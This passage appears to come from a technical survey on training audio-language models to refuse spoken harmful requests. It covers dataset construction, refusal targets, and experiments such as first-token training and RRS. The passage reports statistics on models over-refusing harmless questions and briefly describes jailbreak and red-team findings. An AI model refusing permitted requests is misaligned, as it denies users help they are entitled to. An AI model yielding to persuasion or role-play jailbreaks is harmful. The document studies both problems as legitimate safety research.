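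The training requests also have to be kept out of the test set. For a text model, *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) collected harmful instructions in 11 categories and checked that none overlapped with the evaluation set. *SARSteer* (2025) used 100 randomly chosen pairs from a spoken dataset for alignment and kept the rest for evaluation. A random split keeps the same item from appearing in both sets, but the sets still share a style and a synthesiser.

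### From written to spoken wording

Some written requests don't work when read aloud. Microsoft's *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) describes how the company converted written questions about images into audio for Phi-4-Multimodal, a model that accepts text, images and speech. The company left out datasets whose questions were unsuitable for speech, but the report doesn't list them. In a safety dataset, the obvious candidates for exclusion are requests containing program code, long lists or web addresses. Deleting them all could empty a category such as malicious software, so it may be better to rewrite some as spoken descriptions of the task.

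The remaining requests may still sound written. *SPARD* (2026) reproduces a prompt from Bianchi and others (2024) that has a language model turn questions into commands, so "Is drinking cool?" becomes "List reasons why drinking is cool." *SPARD* also converts another dataset from commands to questions. Microsoft used the question-to-command conversion on public text data for an earlier model family, according to *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024). Using both conversions ensures that the training data includes refusals after both questions and commands.

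These conversions were made for text. A version for speech should also write out numbers and abbreviations, allow contractions, and remove phrases such as "the passage below", which refer to nothing in a recording.

Paraphrasing a request can change its intent. Foo and Lee faced this problem when they paraphrased requests for one of their tests. They had a language model rate how well each paraphrase preserved the original intent, and kept only those that scored at least 4 out of 5 and had a token overlap below 0.3 with the original. The overlap limit removed paraphrases that barely changed the wording. The same check would suit training data.

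### Synthesis in several voices

The choice of synthesiser matters because some refuse to voice harmful text. *Synthetic Voices, Real Threats* (2025) tested five systems on such text. The two conventional ones voiced everything, while the three built on audio-language models often declined. A developer who uses a system that declines may end up with missing clips or with recordings of the synthesiser's own refusal. The most harmful requests would probably be lost most often.

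Projects differ widely in how they use voices. Foo and Lee used one fixed voice, which suits an experiment that compares meanings but is a poor choice for training data. If every harmful request comes in the same voice and the harmless ones don't, the model can learn to refuse requests because of the voice. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, describe the equivalent problem in text models. During refusal training, the model also learns to associate harmless cues in the harmful requests with refusal, and then refuses ordinary requests that contain them. In speech, such cues could include an accent, a speaking rate or the faint artefacts of one synthesiser. The remedy is to assign voices at random and use the same set for the harmless requests, including any benign counterparts.

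Spoken requests can vary in tone as well as speaker. In *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025) made spoken versions of all 520 AdvBench requests with CosyVoice 2, a synthesiser that can imitate a reference recording. The reference recordings came from CREMA-D, a collection of emotional speech labelled by emotion and intensity. Keeping the speaker constant, they made one neutral version of each request and three intensities each of anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness. This gave 16 versions per request and 8,320 clips in total. MiniCPM-o-2.6, one of the models they tested, failed to refuse 5.19% of the neutral requests and 23.72% of the angry ones. Most of the other models varied less, but the result is a reason to include emotional speech as well as neutral speech in the training data.

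### Checking that the words survived

A synthesiser can skip a word or mispronounce it. The standard check is to transcribe each clip with a speech recogniser and compute the word error rate (WER) against the text that the synthesiser was given:

$$\mathrm{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words in the original. Microsoft filtered its spoken questions about images this way but doesn't give the cut-off or say whether it applied the same filter to its spoken safety data.

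A cut-off on the average error is not enough for safety data, because one wrong word can make a harmful request harmless. Yang, Qu and colleagues give the example "How do I teach my dog to kill cats?" If the synthesiser turns "kill" into "kiss", only one of the nine words is wrong, an error rate of 11%, but the request is now harmless and should not be paired with a refusal. A better filter would also require the harmful words to appear in the transcript. Since the recogniser makes mistakes too, a person should listen to a sample of both the accepted and the rejected clips.

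Feng and colleagues relied throughout on human annotators, who first had to label the emotions in a trial set with at least 95% accuracy. At least three annotators then listened to each clip, checked it for noticeable artefacts and fidelity to the written request, and labelled its emotion and intensity. For the emotional versions, they all had to agree on both labels. Otherwise the team synthesised the clip again. This would be expensive for a large training set, but it catches flat or distorted delivery that a transcript can't reveal.

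### A complete record

In the illustrative record below, the source request is a BeaverTails example that Yang, Qu and colleagues print, and the other entries show what a developer might store.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Harm category | Non-violent crime |
| Written request | Can you help me run an illegal gambling club? |
| Spoken wording | I want to run an illegal gambling club. Can you help me with that? |
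| Audio | Synthetic voice 7, neutral tone |
| Recogniser's transcript | I want to run an illegal gambling club. Can you help me with that? |
| Word error rate | 0 of 14 words |
| Written prompt | None |
| Target response | I can't help you run an illegal club. If you'd like to host games legally, I can explain how gambling licences work. |
| Source of response | Backbone's answer to the transcript, checked for harm |

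Training uses only the audio, any written prompt and the target response. The other fields let the developer balance categories, trace a bad clip and rebuild part of the dataset.

### Whose refusal to train on

A person, another model or the backbone itself can write the target response. Human writers give the developer direct control over policy and tone, but they are slow, and a small team may repeat a few stock sentences. Reusing a fixed list of refusals takes less work. *Safe Transformer* (2026), which concerns text models, picks each refusal at random from a short list of sentences such as "I can't do that." These targets are safe, but they include no explanation or alternative.

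Another model can write responses that fit the request, though the examples here all come from text training. For Phi-3, Microsoft had GPT-4 rewrite responses in public safety datasets. *Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization* (2026) requires model-written refusals to be one to three sentences long, with no usable harmful detail and no stock openings such as "I cannot" or "Sorry". They may offer a safe alternative. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) uses explanations as targets instead of the usual refusals. It asks an instruction-tuned model to analyse how and why a request is harmful, then removes empty or malformed responses and audits samples from each harm category.

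Unusual wording in the training refusals may be a disadvantage when the purpose is to restore an existing behaviour. All 300 refusals that Foo and Lee examined from Qwen2.5-Omni began with "I'm". If the backbone still opens refusals this way, training on refusals with the same opening only has to teach it to refuse in a new situation. Banning that opening would mean it also had to learn new wording. Yang, Qu and colleagues relied on the model's usual refusal opening in one of their supervised methods, which trained only the first token of the response, using "I" for harmful requests and the model's usual first token for harmless ones.

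### The backbone's own answers

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeSTA2.5-Audio*, make the case for letting the backbone write its own targets. They started with recordings from 50 public datasets and turned the information about each one into a written description. It contains the words spoken and, where known, details such as the speaker's emotion and the background noise. They joined the description x_text to a prompt p, drawn at random from a pool of thousands, and gave both to Llama 3.1, the backbone. Its answer became the target for the recording itself:

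$$y=\mathrm{Backbone}(x_{\text{text}},p),\qquad L(\theta)=-\log p_\theta(y\mid x_{\text{audio}},p)$$

The audio encoder and the backbone stayed frozen, so training changed only the adapter between them, which has 131 million of the model's 8.8 billion parameters. The adapter learns to produce vectors that lead the backbone to give the same answer it would have given to the text, x_text. For a refusal, x_text would be the transcript of a harmful request.

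As with text replay, the argument is about mismatch: with another model's answers, training has to teach that model's style as well as the meaning of the audio. Lu, Chen and colleagues measured the mismatch by the backbone's perplexity on the T tokens of a target:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(y_t\mid y_{<t},x_{\text{text}},p)\right)$$

As before, π is the unmodified backbone. A perplexity of 1.61 means the backbone gave each token a probability of about 62% on a geometric average, and 4.85 means about 21%. Versions of the model were trained on 500,000 examples with the same recordings and prompts but answers from different models. Higher is better in the table's last three columns.

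| Backbone | Answers written by | Perplexity | Audio tasks, Dynamic-SUPERB | Multi-step questions, SAKURA | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Llama 3.1 8B (itself) | 1.61 | 66.10 | 61.25 | 91.51 |
| Frozen | Llama 3.1 70B | 2.20 | 69.44 | 67.35 | 89.73 |
| Frozen | Gemma 3 12B | 4.85 | 58.18 | 32.25 | 90.92 |
| Frozen | Qwen2.5 7B | 3.54 | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed |
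| With LoRA | Llama 3.1 8B (itself) | 1.61 | 66.52 | 64.85 | 91.17 |
| With LoRA | Qwen2.5 7B | 3.54 | 69.43 | 52.85 | 84.07 |

With Qwen's answers and a frozen backbone, the model began to produce repetitive or nonsensical text after the fourth pass over the data. Adding LoRA prevented the collapse, but instruction following was about seven points lower than with self-generated answers. The evidence for using the backbone's own answers is good, but the larger Llama's answers did better on two of the three measures, so answers from a closely related model may work as well. Perplexity also doesn't reliably predict the damage, since Gemma's answers had a higher perplexity than Qwen's but caused no collapse.

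None of these measures tests refusals. The experiment also replaced every answer in the training set, whereas spoken safety data would be a small part of the set. A few thousand refusals written by another model are unlikely to cause a collapse, though they may still change how the model words its refusals.

Self-generated speech targets have the same weakness as self-generated replay: if the model doesn't refuse a harmful request, neither will the target it writes. Feng and colleagues gave several audio-language models the AdvBench requests as text and measured the share of answers that lacked a stock refusal phrase. It was 2.69% for DeSTA2.5-Audio, 19.81% for the 7-billion-parameter SALMONN and 56.35% for Typhoon-audio. A developer who let Typhoon-audio write its own targets would therefore train it to comply with many of the requests. Because these models had already been adapted, their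 original backbones may refuse more often, so it is worth generating the targets with the backbone from before speech training.

Keyword matching is no more reliable for screening targets than for scoring answers. For the 13-billion-parameter SALMONN, 30.38% of the answers to typed requests lacked a refusal phrase, but GPT-4o rated 48.46% unsafe, so at least 18% of the answers contained a refusal phrase and were still rated unsafe. Each target's full content therefore needs to be checked.

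Yang, Qu and colleagues report that Qwen-Audio, the extreme case, refused none of their harmful questions. To get refusals from it, they added a sentence to the prompt asking it to refuse because the question violated safety policy. They used the resulting internal activations rather than the text, but the same method could produce written training targets. Developers could generate refusals with the safety instruction, check them, and then train the model on them without the instruction, so that it learns to refuse unprompted. These refusals would replace the model's ordinary answers as targets because the ordinary answers were harmful.

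### Audio alone, or audio with a written prompt

Microsoft formats every Phi-4-Multimodal speech example as a recording, then a written task prompt, then the response. When the request is spoken, the prompt is empty. *SARSteer* instead gives every harmful recording the same written instruction, which asks for detailed steps answering the question in the audio.

Training on only one of these formats may leave a model unprepared for the other. When the audio stands alone, the response comes directly after the speech vectors. With a written prompt, it comes after typed words that look harmless and ask for an answer. In the SEA experiments, untrained Qwen2-Audio handled this combination far worse than fully spoken requests. A model trained on audio alone has never had to refuse after such an instruction, while a model that always sees the same typed instruction with its refusals may come to depend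 on it.

Yang, Qu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write ten versions of the instruction and drew one at random at each training step. They never trained on audio alone, yet their method improved safety for audio alone as well as for text alone and audio with text. This suggests that some of the benefit carries across formats. But the method shifts internal representations instead of training on written refusals, so supervised training may not transfer as well.

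Lu, Chen and colleagues offer indirect support for varied prompts. When they used one fixed prompt instead of their large pool, the score on audio tasks fell from 66.10 to 61.71 and the score on multi-step questions fell from 61.25 to 49.85. A sensible design for safety data would present some requests as audio alone and others with a randomly chosen prompt, and treat harmless requests the same way so that the format doesn't become a cue for refusal.

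### Phi-4-Multimodal

Phi-4-Multimodal is a released model trained on spoken safety data. Microsoft built it on Phi-4-Mini, a text model with 3.8 billion parameters, and kept that backbone frozen. To handle speech, Microsoft added an encoder, a projector and a LoRA module, then trained the projector and LoRA module on about 100 million weighted speech and audio examples. This stage included the spoken safety data, but Microsoft doesn't say how much.

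Microsoft describes its method for building Phi-4's text safety data as almost identical to the one for Phi-3, which combined modified public datasets with in-house data aimed at weaknesses found by a red team, a group that attacks a model to find its failures. The Phi-3 developers repeated the cycle of training, testing and attack several times, and the share of harmful responses to the red team's prompts fell by 75% on average. For Phi-4, they also used GPT-4o-mini to translate the safety data into the other main supported languages, and verified the translations. They then converted these text datasets into spoken safety data with text-to-speech (TTS).

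Microsoft then measured the share of responses with harmful content, in per cent:

| Harm | Phi-4-Multimodal, speech | Phi-4-Multimodal, text | Phi-4-Mini, text | GPT-4o, speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 4 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Sexual content | 4 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Self-harm | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hateful content | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 3.25 | 4 | 3.75 | 1 |

Speech and text input therefore gave similar results, and GPT-4o, a much larger model, was somewhat safer on speech. Microsoft does not report how many test conversations these percentages are based on, so small differences may be due to chance. In independent tests, Aloufi and colleagues found a small gap in the other direction, with Phi-4-Multimodal giving slightly more toxic responses to audio than to the same requests in text.

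The results are less favourable on XSTest, a text benchmark with 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that can look harmful, such as "How can I kill a python process?" Phi-4-Multimodal refused 92% of the harmful prompts, three fewer prompts than Phi-4-Mini (93.5%), and 26.4% of the harmless ones, 14 more than Phi-4-Mini (20.8%). Microsoft reports no equivalent test with spoken prompts.

The model's design makes it doubtful that the spoken refusals caused the extra caution. Microsoft says that the frozen backbone leaves text-only performance unchanged. If text prompts do bypass the speech modules, training on audio can't have altered these answers. Yet the models' text results also differ under known jailbreaks, where the harmful-response rate was 2.25% for Phi-4-Multimodal and 1.25% for Phi-4-Mini. Microsoft doesn't explain the differences, which could come from random variation, a different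 version of the backbone, or modules that were active during the text test.

More importantly, Microsoft doesn't report results for the model before it added the spoken safety data, or for a version trained without it. So the 3.25% measures how the finished model behaves on Microsoft's test, but we can't tell how much of that behaviour came from the spoken refusals and how much from the backbone.

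Microsoft acknowledges that the recordings contain only voices and that the training included no audio-specific jailbreaks. The red team also found that Phi-4-Multimodal was more susceptible to producing undesirable output when the attacker manipulated the context or used persuasion. This applied in all languages, although persuasion worked mostly in French and Italian.

Reading text safety datasets aloud also misses requests whose harm depends on the user's voice, because written requests have no voice to judge. Microsoft tested one such case by asking Phi-4-Multimodal to infer sensitive attributes, such as ethnicity, religion or medical conditions, from how the user sounded. The model did so for 27% of the prompts, compared with 49% for Qwen2-Audio. A system prompt lowered Phi-4-Multimodal's rate to 0.4%. Developers who want a model to refuse without such a prompt must write examples of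 these requests specially.

### Other developers' models

Lu, Chen and colleagues describe DeSTA2.5-Audio's training data in some detail and mention no safety data. The data includes read speech, conversations, accents, emotional speech, environmental sounds and music. In their test, the model still refused 98.27% of AdvBench's 520 requests when they were spoken, nine fewer than Phi-4-Multimodal, which refused all of them. A chain that transcribed the speech with Whisper and passed the text to Llama 3.1 refused 98.08%. DeSTA2.5-Audio also receives a transcript, so its refusals probably come from the backbone processing the text.

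A high refusal rate on plain spoken requests is therefore poor evidence that a developer used spoken safety data. In the same test, GPT-4o-Audio refused 98.65% of requests, Qwen2-Audio 96.73%, GLM-4-Voice 88.08% and Moshi 44.23%. On Foo and Lee's harmful requests, most of them also from AdvBench, refusal rates were 100% for Qwen2.5-Omni, 83% for Ultravox, 68% for Audio Flamingo 3 and 60% for Voxtral. These rates are useful for finding models that might benefit from a repair, but not for determining how developers trained them. DeSTA2.5-Audio's rate was 11 percentage points lower in Foo and Lee's test than in its developers' test, so even the ranking of models depends on the requests and the setup.

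## Training on spoken refusals without losing harmless requests

To measure what spoken refusals contribute, Yang, Qu and colleagues tested three speech models before and after training on them, using several versions of the training data. They counted both harmful answers and refusals of harmless questions. Among published experiments on speech models, theirs comes closest to a controlled comparison. Most versions of the data made harmful answers rare, but the share of harmless questions refused ranged from under 1% to 85%.

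### Three models and three spoken datasets

The models were Qwen-Audio, Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni, three generations of one family. Before this training, Qwen-Audio gave harmful answers to 56.65% of spoken harmful questions that came with a written prompt, compared with 28.11% for Qwen2-Audio and 10.0% for Qwen2.5-Omni.

All the training questions came from BeaverTails. The Basic dataset has 1,400 questions with written responses, drawn at random from BeaverTails entries whose responses are labeled "safe". It includes both harmful and harmless questions, but the paper doesn't give the proportion. The Mirror dataset has 700 harmful questions, sampled by category, each with a benign counterpart. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the counterparts by changing one to three words. For example, it changed a question about teaching a dog to kill cats into one about teaching it to befriend them. The Parallel dataset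 keeps the 700 harmful questions but replaces the counterparts with random harmless questions from BeaverTails, such as "What is hot cold cognition?"

Google's text-to-speech system converted every question to speech in an American English voice picked at random from three types of synthesiser, so the voice did not indicate whether a question was harmful.

Yang, Qu and colleagues froze the audio encoder and trained LoRA modules on the backbone for ten passes over the data, which took about 35 minutes on two A100 graphics cards. To every training loss they added a penalty on changes to the weights:

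$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert_2^2$$

Here θ₀ stands for the original weights. The penalty grows with the square of the change from these weights, so it discourages large changes much more than small ones. It is meant to limit forgetting and keep the model from starting to refuse harmless questions.

The test questions came from *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel* (2025), an earlier benchmark by the same group, in three forms: audio with a written prompt, text alone, and audio alone, which Qwen-Audio doesn't support. Each model answered every question five times. The reported percentages fit 1,750 answers to 350 questions, so an over-refusal rate of 1.31% means 23 refusals. Five answers to the same question aren't independent, and the paper reports no repeated training runs, so differences of about one percentage point mean little.

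### Four kinds of supervised training

The most familiar variant trained the models to reproduce the full written responses in Basic.

Two other variants used the first-token training mentioned earlier. The loss covers only the first token of the response, y₁, given the recording a and the prompt x:

$$L_{\text{first}}(\theta)=-\log p_\theta(y_1\mid a,x)$$

The training target was the token "I" for harmful questions and the original model's first token for harmless ones. One variant used Mirror and the other Parallel. A single token can be enough because these models rarely start an ordinary answer with "I"; the original models did so on less than 1% of the harmless questions in Mirror. Once the model has written "I", it usually completes the refusal from what it had already learned.

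The last variant, "deep" training, follows a method that Qi and others (2025) developed for text models. Each refusal example begins with up to ten tokens of a compliant answer, such as "The first step is", and then switches to a refusal. This should teach the model to refuse even after it has started to comply. The harmless questions in Mirror got ordinary full answers.

All rates are in per cent. The three middle columns give harmful-response rates.

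| Model and training | Audio with prompt | Text alone | Audio alone | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen-Audio**, before | 56.65 | 19.49 | – | 1.14 |
| Full responses, Basic | 24.86 | 36.29 | – | 0.40 |
| First token, Mirror | 7.60 | 3.77 | – | 7.83 |
| First token, Parallel | 2.11 | 1.77 | – | 18.06 |
| Deep, Mirror | 0.34 | 1.26 | – | 85.49 |
| **Qwen2-Audio**, before | 28.11 | 10.93 | 6.17 | 1.31 |
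| Full responses, Basic | 19.66 | 36.11 | 19.83 | 0.74 |
| First token, Mirror | 2.63 | 1.43 | 1.31 | 10.11 |
| First token, Parallel | 1.94 | 1.03 | 0.86 | 16.63 |
| Deep, Mirror | 2.51 | 1.31 | 1.43 | 16.69 |
| **Qwen2.5-Omni**, before | 10.00 | 13.09 | 8.63 | 1.66 |
| Full responses, Basic | 34.00 | 24.00 | 12.74 | 0.29 |
| First token, Mirror | 2.23 | 2.57 | 1.54 | 6.17 |
| First token, Parallel | 0.80 | 1.66 | 1.09 | 8.00 |
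| Deep, Mirror | 1.94 | 2.97 | 2.46 | 34.23 |

First-token training on Mirror brought every harmful-response rate below 8%. In Qwen2-Audio, the rate fell from 10.93% to 1.43% on text and from 6.17% to 1.31% on audio alone. However, the training also raised over-refusal from 1.31% to 10.11%, or from 23 refused answers to 177.

Deep training made Qwen-Audio refuse most harmless questions. Yang, Qu and colleagues don't explain why. Phrases like "The first step is" also open harmless answers, so the model may have learned to follow them with a refusal whatever the question. If so, many of the refusals should begin a few words into the answer, which would be easy to check.

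### Why full responses failed

Training on full responses raised Qwen2-Audio's harmful-response rate from 10.93% to 36.11% on text and from 6.17% to 19.83% on audio alone. Qwen2.5-Omni got worse on text, audio alone, and audio with a prompt. The two older models improved only on audio with a prompt.

Yang, Qu and colleagues blame the data, arguing that there is no dedicated safety dataset for audio-language models and that text datasets don't suit all the combinations of input these models accept. This may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't fit the results on text-only input very well. A dataset written for text should do the least damage on text, yet all three models got worse there.

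The quality of the responses is a more likely cause, although this is conjecture. BeaverTails had the same effect on most of the text models that Fang and colleagues fine-tuned. A response labelled "safe" also may not be a refusal, since the labeller may have accepted a partial answer to a harmful question. A model trained on such responses learns to start answering, and may then say something worse at test time. The over-refusal rates also fit this explanation, because all three fell below 1%.

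The three models' harmful-response rates on audio with a prompt also became more similar, ranging from 10% to 57% before training and from 20% to 34% afterwards. We would expect roughly this if each model had learned to respond more like the examples in the dataset and less as it had before.

Response length alone probably isn't the problem, because Deep training also used full responses and produced low harmful-response rates in every model. But Deep training differed from the Basic run in its questions, its responses and the compliant openings, so comparing the two can't isolate the cause. Training on plain full refusals to the Mirror questions would be a better test. If that worked, the problem would be Basic's contents. If it failed too, the problem would more likely be the loss, in which the decisive first token is only one of many.

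### How many refusals a harmful answer is worth

To rank the variants, Yang, Qu and colleagues combine the two error rates into a "net safety improvement". With H for the harmful-response rate and R for the over-refusal rate,

$$\mathrm{NSI}=(H_{\text{before}}-H_{\text{after}})-(R_{\text{after}}-R_{\text{before}})$$

For Qwen-Audio after first-token training on Mirror, tested on audio with a prompt, this gives

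$$(56.65-7.60)-(7.83-1.14)=49.05-6.69=42.36$$

The same calculation for text gives 9.03, and the average of the two is 25.70. Training on Parallel averages 19.21, and deep training −47.08.

The subtraction treats one percentage point of harmful answers as equal to one percentage point of needless refusals. These are percentages of different things, and most users ask harmless questions. Let π be the share of requests that are harmful, c_H the cost of a harmful answer and c_R the cost of a needless refusal. The average benefit per request is then

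$$\pi\,c_H\,(H_{\text{before}}-H_{\text{after}})-(1-\pi)\,c_R\,(R_{\text{after}}-R_{\text{before}})$$

This is proportional to the net safety improvement only when πc_H = (1 − π)c_R. If 1% of requests are harmful, this condition holds only if a harmful answer is 99 times as bad as a needless refusal.

Suppose Qwen-Audio receives 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful. At the measured rates, the training prevents about 49 harmful answers and adds about 662 needless refusals. It is worthwhile if preventing one harmful answer matters more than avoiding 13.5 needless refusals. For Qwen2-Audio on audio alone, the same method prevents about 5 harmful answers and adds about 871 needless refusals, which raises that threshold to about 179. The net safety improvement in that case is −3.94. The real number of needless refusals would be lower if everyday requests resemble harmful ones less than the test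 questions do.

Developers will weigh answering harmful requests against refusing harmless ones differently for a children's toy than for a medical transcription service. Microsoft released Phi-4-Multimodal even though it refused about a quarter of the prompts in a test made of harmless requests that look alarming. Reporting the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests separately is more useful than reporting a single score, because readers can then apply their own weights.

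### What benign counterparts add

Mirror and Parallel contain the same harmful questions and the same number of harmless ones, so comparing them shows the effect of which harmless questions are chosen. Training on Mirror led to less over-refusal than training on Parallel in all three models, by 10.2 points in Qwen-Audio, 6.5 in Qwen2-Audio and 1.8 in Qwen2.5-Omni. It also led to slightly higher harmful-response rates in every test. The largest difference was 5.5 points, for Qwen-Audio on audio with a prompt, and most were below 1.5. Part of the drop in over-refusal therefore comes from the models refusing less in general, but in every case the drop was larger than the rise in harmful responses.

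A simple classifier shows why counterparts should help. Suppose it refuses a question with probability p, which depends on a weighted sum of the features in the question. Write p_h for the probability on a harmful question and p_b for the probability on the harmless question paired with it. One step of ordinary logistic training changes the weight of feature j by

$$\Delta w_j=\eta\left[(1-p_h)\,\phi_j(x_h)-p_b\,\phi_j(x_b)\right]$$

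where η is the step size and φ_j is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. The words "teach my dog" appear in both halves of a Mirror pair, so their weight changes by η(1 − p_h − p_b). Once the two probabilities add up to more than one, the weight goes down. In Parallel, the harmless question usually lacks those words. The change is then η(1 − p_h), which is never negative, and the words become evidence for refusing.

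The formula also predicts a temporary problem. If the model refuses nothing at first, both probabilities are near zero and even shared words gain weight. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, observed something similar in text models. As refusal training progressed, the models more often refused both harmful prompts and harmless ones that sounded alarming. Early on, the probability of refusing a question about how hurricanes form reached about 10%.

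They explain this through gradients. Training on one prompt changes the model's response to another roughly in proportion to how similar the two prompts' gradients are, and harmful and alarming prompts had very similar gradients throughout. To fix this, they add a stage before refusal training that pushes the two groups apart at a middle layer while keeping the later layers fixed. They report less over-refusal with little loss of safety. However, the 250 alarming prompts used in that stage came from XSTest, also one of the test sets, so that result isn't independent.

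Xue and colleagues tested the effect of close counterparts directly, again in text. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training request and keep the rest, and checked that GPT-4o would answer the harmless versions. A Llama 3 model trained only on refusals refused all of these versions, and still refused 96% after GPT-4o reworded them and dropped several details.

They then compared two sources of harmless training data, about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and 248 examples built from the cleaned-up requests. The model refused 95.75% of a set of school mathematics problems when trained with Alpaca, and 0.99% when trained with the 248 examples. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, the refusal rate fell from 99.85% to 59.21%, still far above the 16.83% before safety training. Harmful answers rose from 1.36% to 7.95% on one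 benchmark.

The Alpaca result is so extreme that the comparison probably makes the matched data look better than it is. Lu, Xu and colleagues also mixed Alpaca examples with refusals, 20,000 to 1,000, and their models refused somewhat more than 20% of harmless prompts that sound alarming. That is a real problem, but far smaller than refusing almost all of them. The models and test sets differ, so the two Alpaca results are only roughly comparable.

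A counterpart has to be harmless, sound natural and differ from the original in the part that makes it harmful. Yang, Qu and colleagues' instructions to GPT-4-Turbo include the example rewrite "How do I prevent illegal drugs?", which few people would say. If many counterparts sound odd, the speech model can learn to answer odd questions and refuse fluent ones. Foo and Lee had a related problem when their templated harmless requests inflated the refusal direction.

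Rewriting words also doesn't help with requests that background sounds make harmless, like those in *AOR-Bench*. Training data for these requests would need recordings of the same sentence with different background sounds, paired with different responses.

### One harmless prompt for each harmful one

Mirror and Parallel both use equal numbers of harmful and harmless questions, so they can't show the effect of that balance. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) compared training two Llama text models on harmful prompts alone with training them on an equal mix of harmful and harmless prompts. The harmful prompts were jailbreaks, which wrap a request in role play or a hypothetical story to get past refusals. The harmless prompts wrapped innocent requests in the same way.

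For each of 5,000 jailbreaks, the researchers sampled 64 responses from the model and had three classifiers vote on whether each response was harmful. They kept the jailbreaks that succeeded in some samples and failed in others, and trained the model on one of its own safe responses to each. One version used the half of these jailbreaks that succeeded most often, and another used a random half. The mixed versions alternated the same jailbreaks with harmless prompts, also paired with the model's own answers.

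| Model and training | Harmful answers to jailbreaks, % | Refusals of harmless prompts shaped like jailbreaks, % | Refusals of plain harmless prompts, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3 8B**, before | 11.5 | 22.4 | 4.5 |
| Hardest half, alone | 2.1 | 83.8 | 32.0 |
| Hardest half, mixed | 5.1 | 49.0 | 14.3 |
| Random half, alone | 3.1 | 78.6 | 35.7 |
| Random half, mixed | 7.9 | 30.0 | 16.7 |
| **Llama 3.2 3B**, before | 20.1 | 14.3 | 5.1 |
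| Hardest half, alone | 1.1 | 90.0 | 55.1 |
| Hardest half, mixed | 3.4 | 66.2 | 19.0 |
| Random half, alone | 0.9 | 91.4 | 43.5 |
| Random half, mixed | 6.8 | 52.4 | 13.7 |

Mixing cut refusals of plain harmless prompts by more than half but raised harmful answers by 2 to 6 points. Even the best mixed model still refused 30% of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, up from 22% before training. Choosing the hardest jailbreaks made the mixed models safer but also made them refuse more of these prompts.

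Gupta and colleagues argue that ordinary harmless prompts would have helped less, since over-refusal occurs mainly on prompts that look like attacks, but they didn't test this. The speech experiment included a similar comparison, in which Parallel, a one-to-one mixture with unrelated questions, did worse than Mirror on over-refusal. Neither experiment varied the ratio, so they don't show that one to one is the best choice.

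### Training representations without written responses

Yang, Qu and colleagues' own method, RRS ("reshaping representation space"), keeps the Mirror dataset but changes the training target. The target is now the final vector the model computes just before it produces the first word of its answer.

Write that vector as V, with entries v_p. The model's score for starting with "I" is a weighted sum of the entries:

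$$L_{\text{I}}=\sum_p w_p v_p$$

The weights w_p belong to the output layer, so increasing entries with positive weights or decreasing entries with negative ones makes "I" more likely. RRS searches for a change that makes "I" more likely and resembles what happens when the model actually refuses.

The original model first processes each harmful recording with an extra written sentence asking it to refuse, which gives a vector Ṽ. It also processes the benign counterpart with the normal prompt, which gives V. The average difference over the N = 700 pairs is

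$$\Delta\bar V=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\tilde V(h_n)-V(b_n)\right)$$

where h_n is a harmful question and b_n its counterpart. Some of this difference reflects refusal, and some reflects the changed words or the added sentence. To remove part of the second kind, the method ranks the entries by w_pΔv̄_p, their contribution to the score for "I", keeps the top share and sets the rest to zero. The result is the safety vector ΔV̄ˢ.

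Each training question then gets a fixed target, computed from the original model:

$$V^{\text{target}}(d)=\begin{cases}V_{\theta_0}(d)+\Delta\bar V^{s} & \text{if } d \text{ is harmful}\\ V_{\theta_0}(d)-\Delta\bar V^{s} & \text{if } d \text{ is harmless}\end{cases}$$

Training moves the model's own vectors towards these targets while the penalty holds the weights near their old values:

$$L(\theta)=\sum_{d}\left\lVert V_\theta(d)-V^{\text{target}}(d)\right\rVert_2^2+\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert_2^2$$

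The subtraction for harmless questions matters because it means RRS moves them further from refusal, whereas first-token training teaches the model to keep its usual opening on them. Yang, Qu and colleagues call RRS unsupervised because it needs no written responses, though it does need questions labelled as harmful or harmless.

The table compares RRS with the best supervised variant. The last column is a helpfulness score for spoken conversation on AIR-Bench, from 0 to 10.

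| Model and training | Audio with prompt, % | Text alone, % | Audio alone, % | Over-refusal, % | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen-Audio**, before | 56.65 | 19.49 | – | 1.14 | 6.03 |
| First token, Mirror | 7.60 | 3.77 | – | 7.83 | 5.56 |
| RRS | 7.54 | 0.46 | – | 2.51 | 5.43 |
| RRS without penalty | 6.86 | 0.74 | – | 4.46 | 4.66 |
| **Qwen2-Audio**, before | 28.11 | 10.93 | 6.17 | 1.31 | 6.86 |
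| First token, Mirror | 2.63 | 1.43 | 1.31 | 10.11 | 6.83 |
| RRS | 5.94 | 2.80 | 2.40 | 2.06 | 6.83 |
| RRS without penalty | 5.43 | 2.63 | 2.57 | 9.14 | 6.76 |
| **Qwen2.5-Omni**, before | 10.00 | 13.09 | 8.63 | 1.66 | 5.59 |
| First token, Mirror | 2.23 | 2.57 | 1.54 | 6.17 | 5.24 |
| RRS | 2.06 | 2.69 | 1.66 | 2.17 | 5.53 |
| RRS without penalty | 1.77 | 3.37 | 2.40 | 2.91 | 5.51 |

RRS raised over-refusal by 0.88 points on average, compared with 6.67 for first-token training. RRS's harmful-response rates were similar to those of first-token training in Qwen2.5-Omni, equal or lower in Qwen-Audio, and somewhat higher in Qwen2-Audio.

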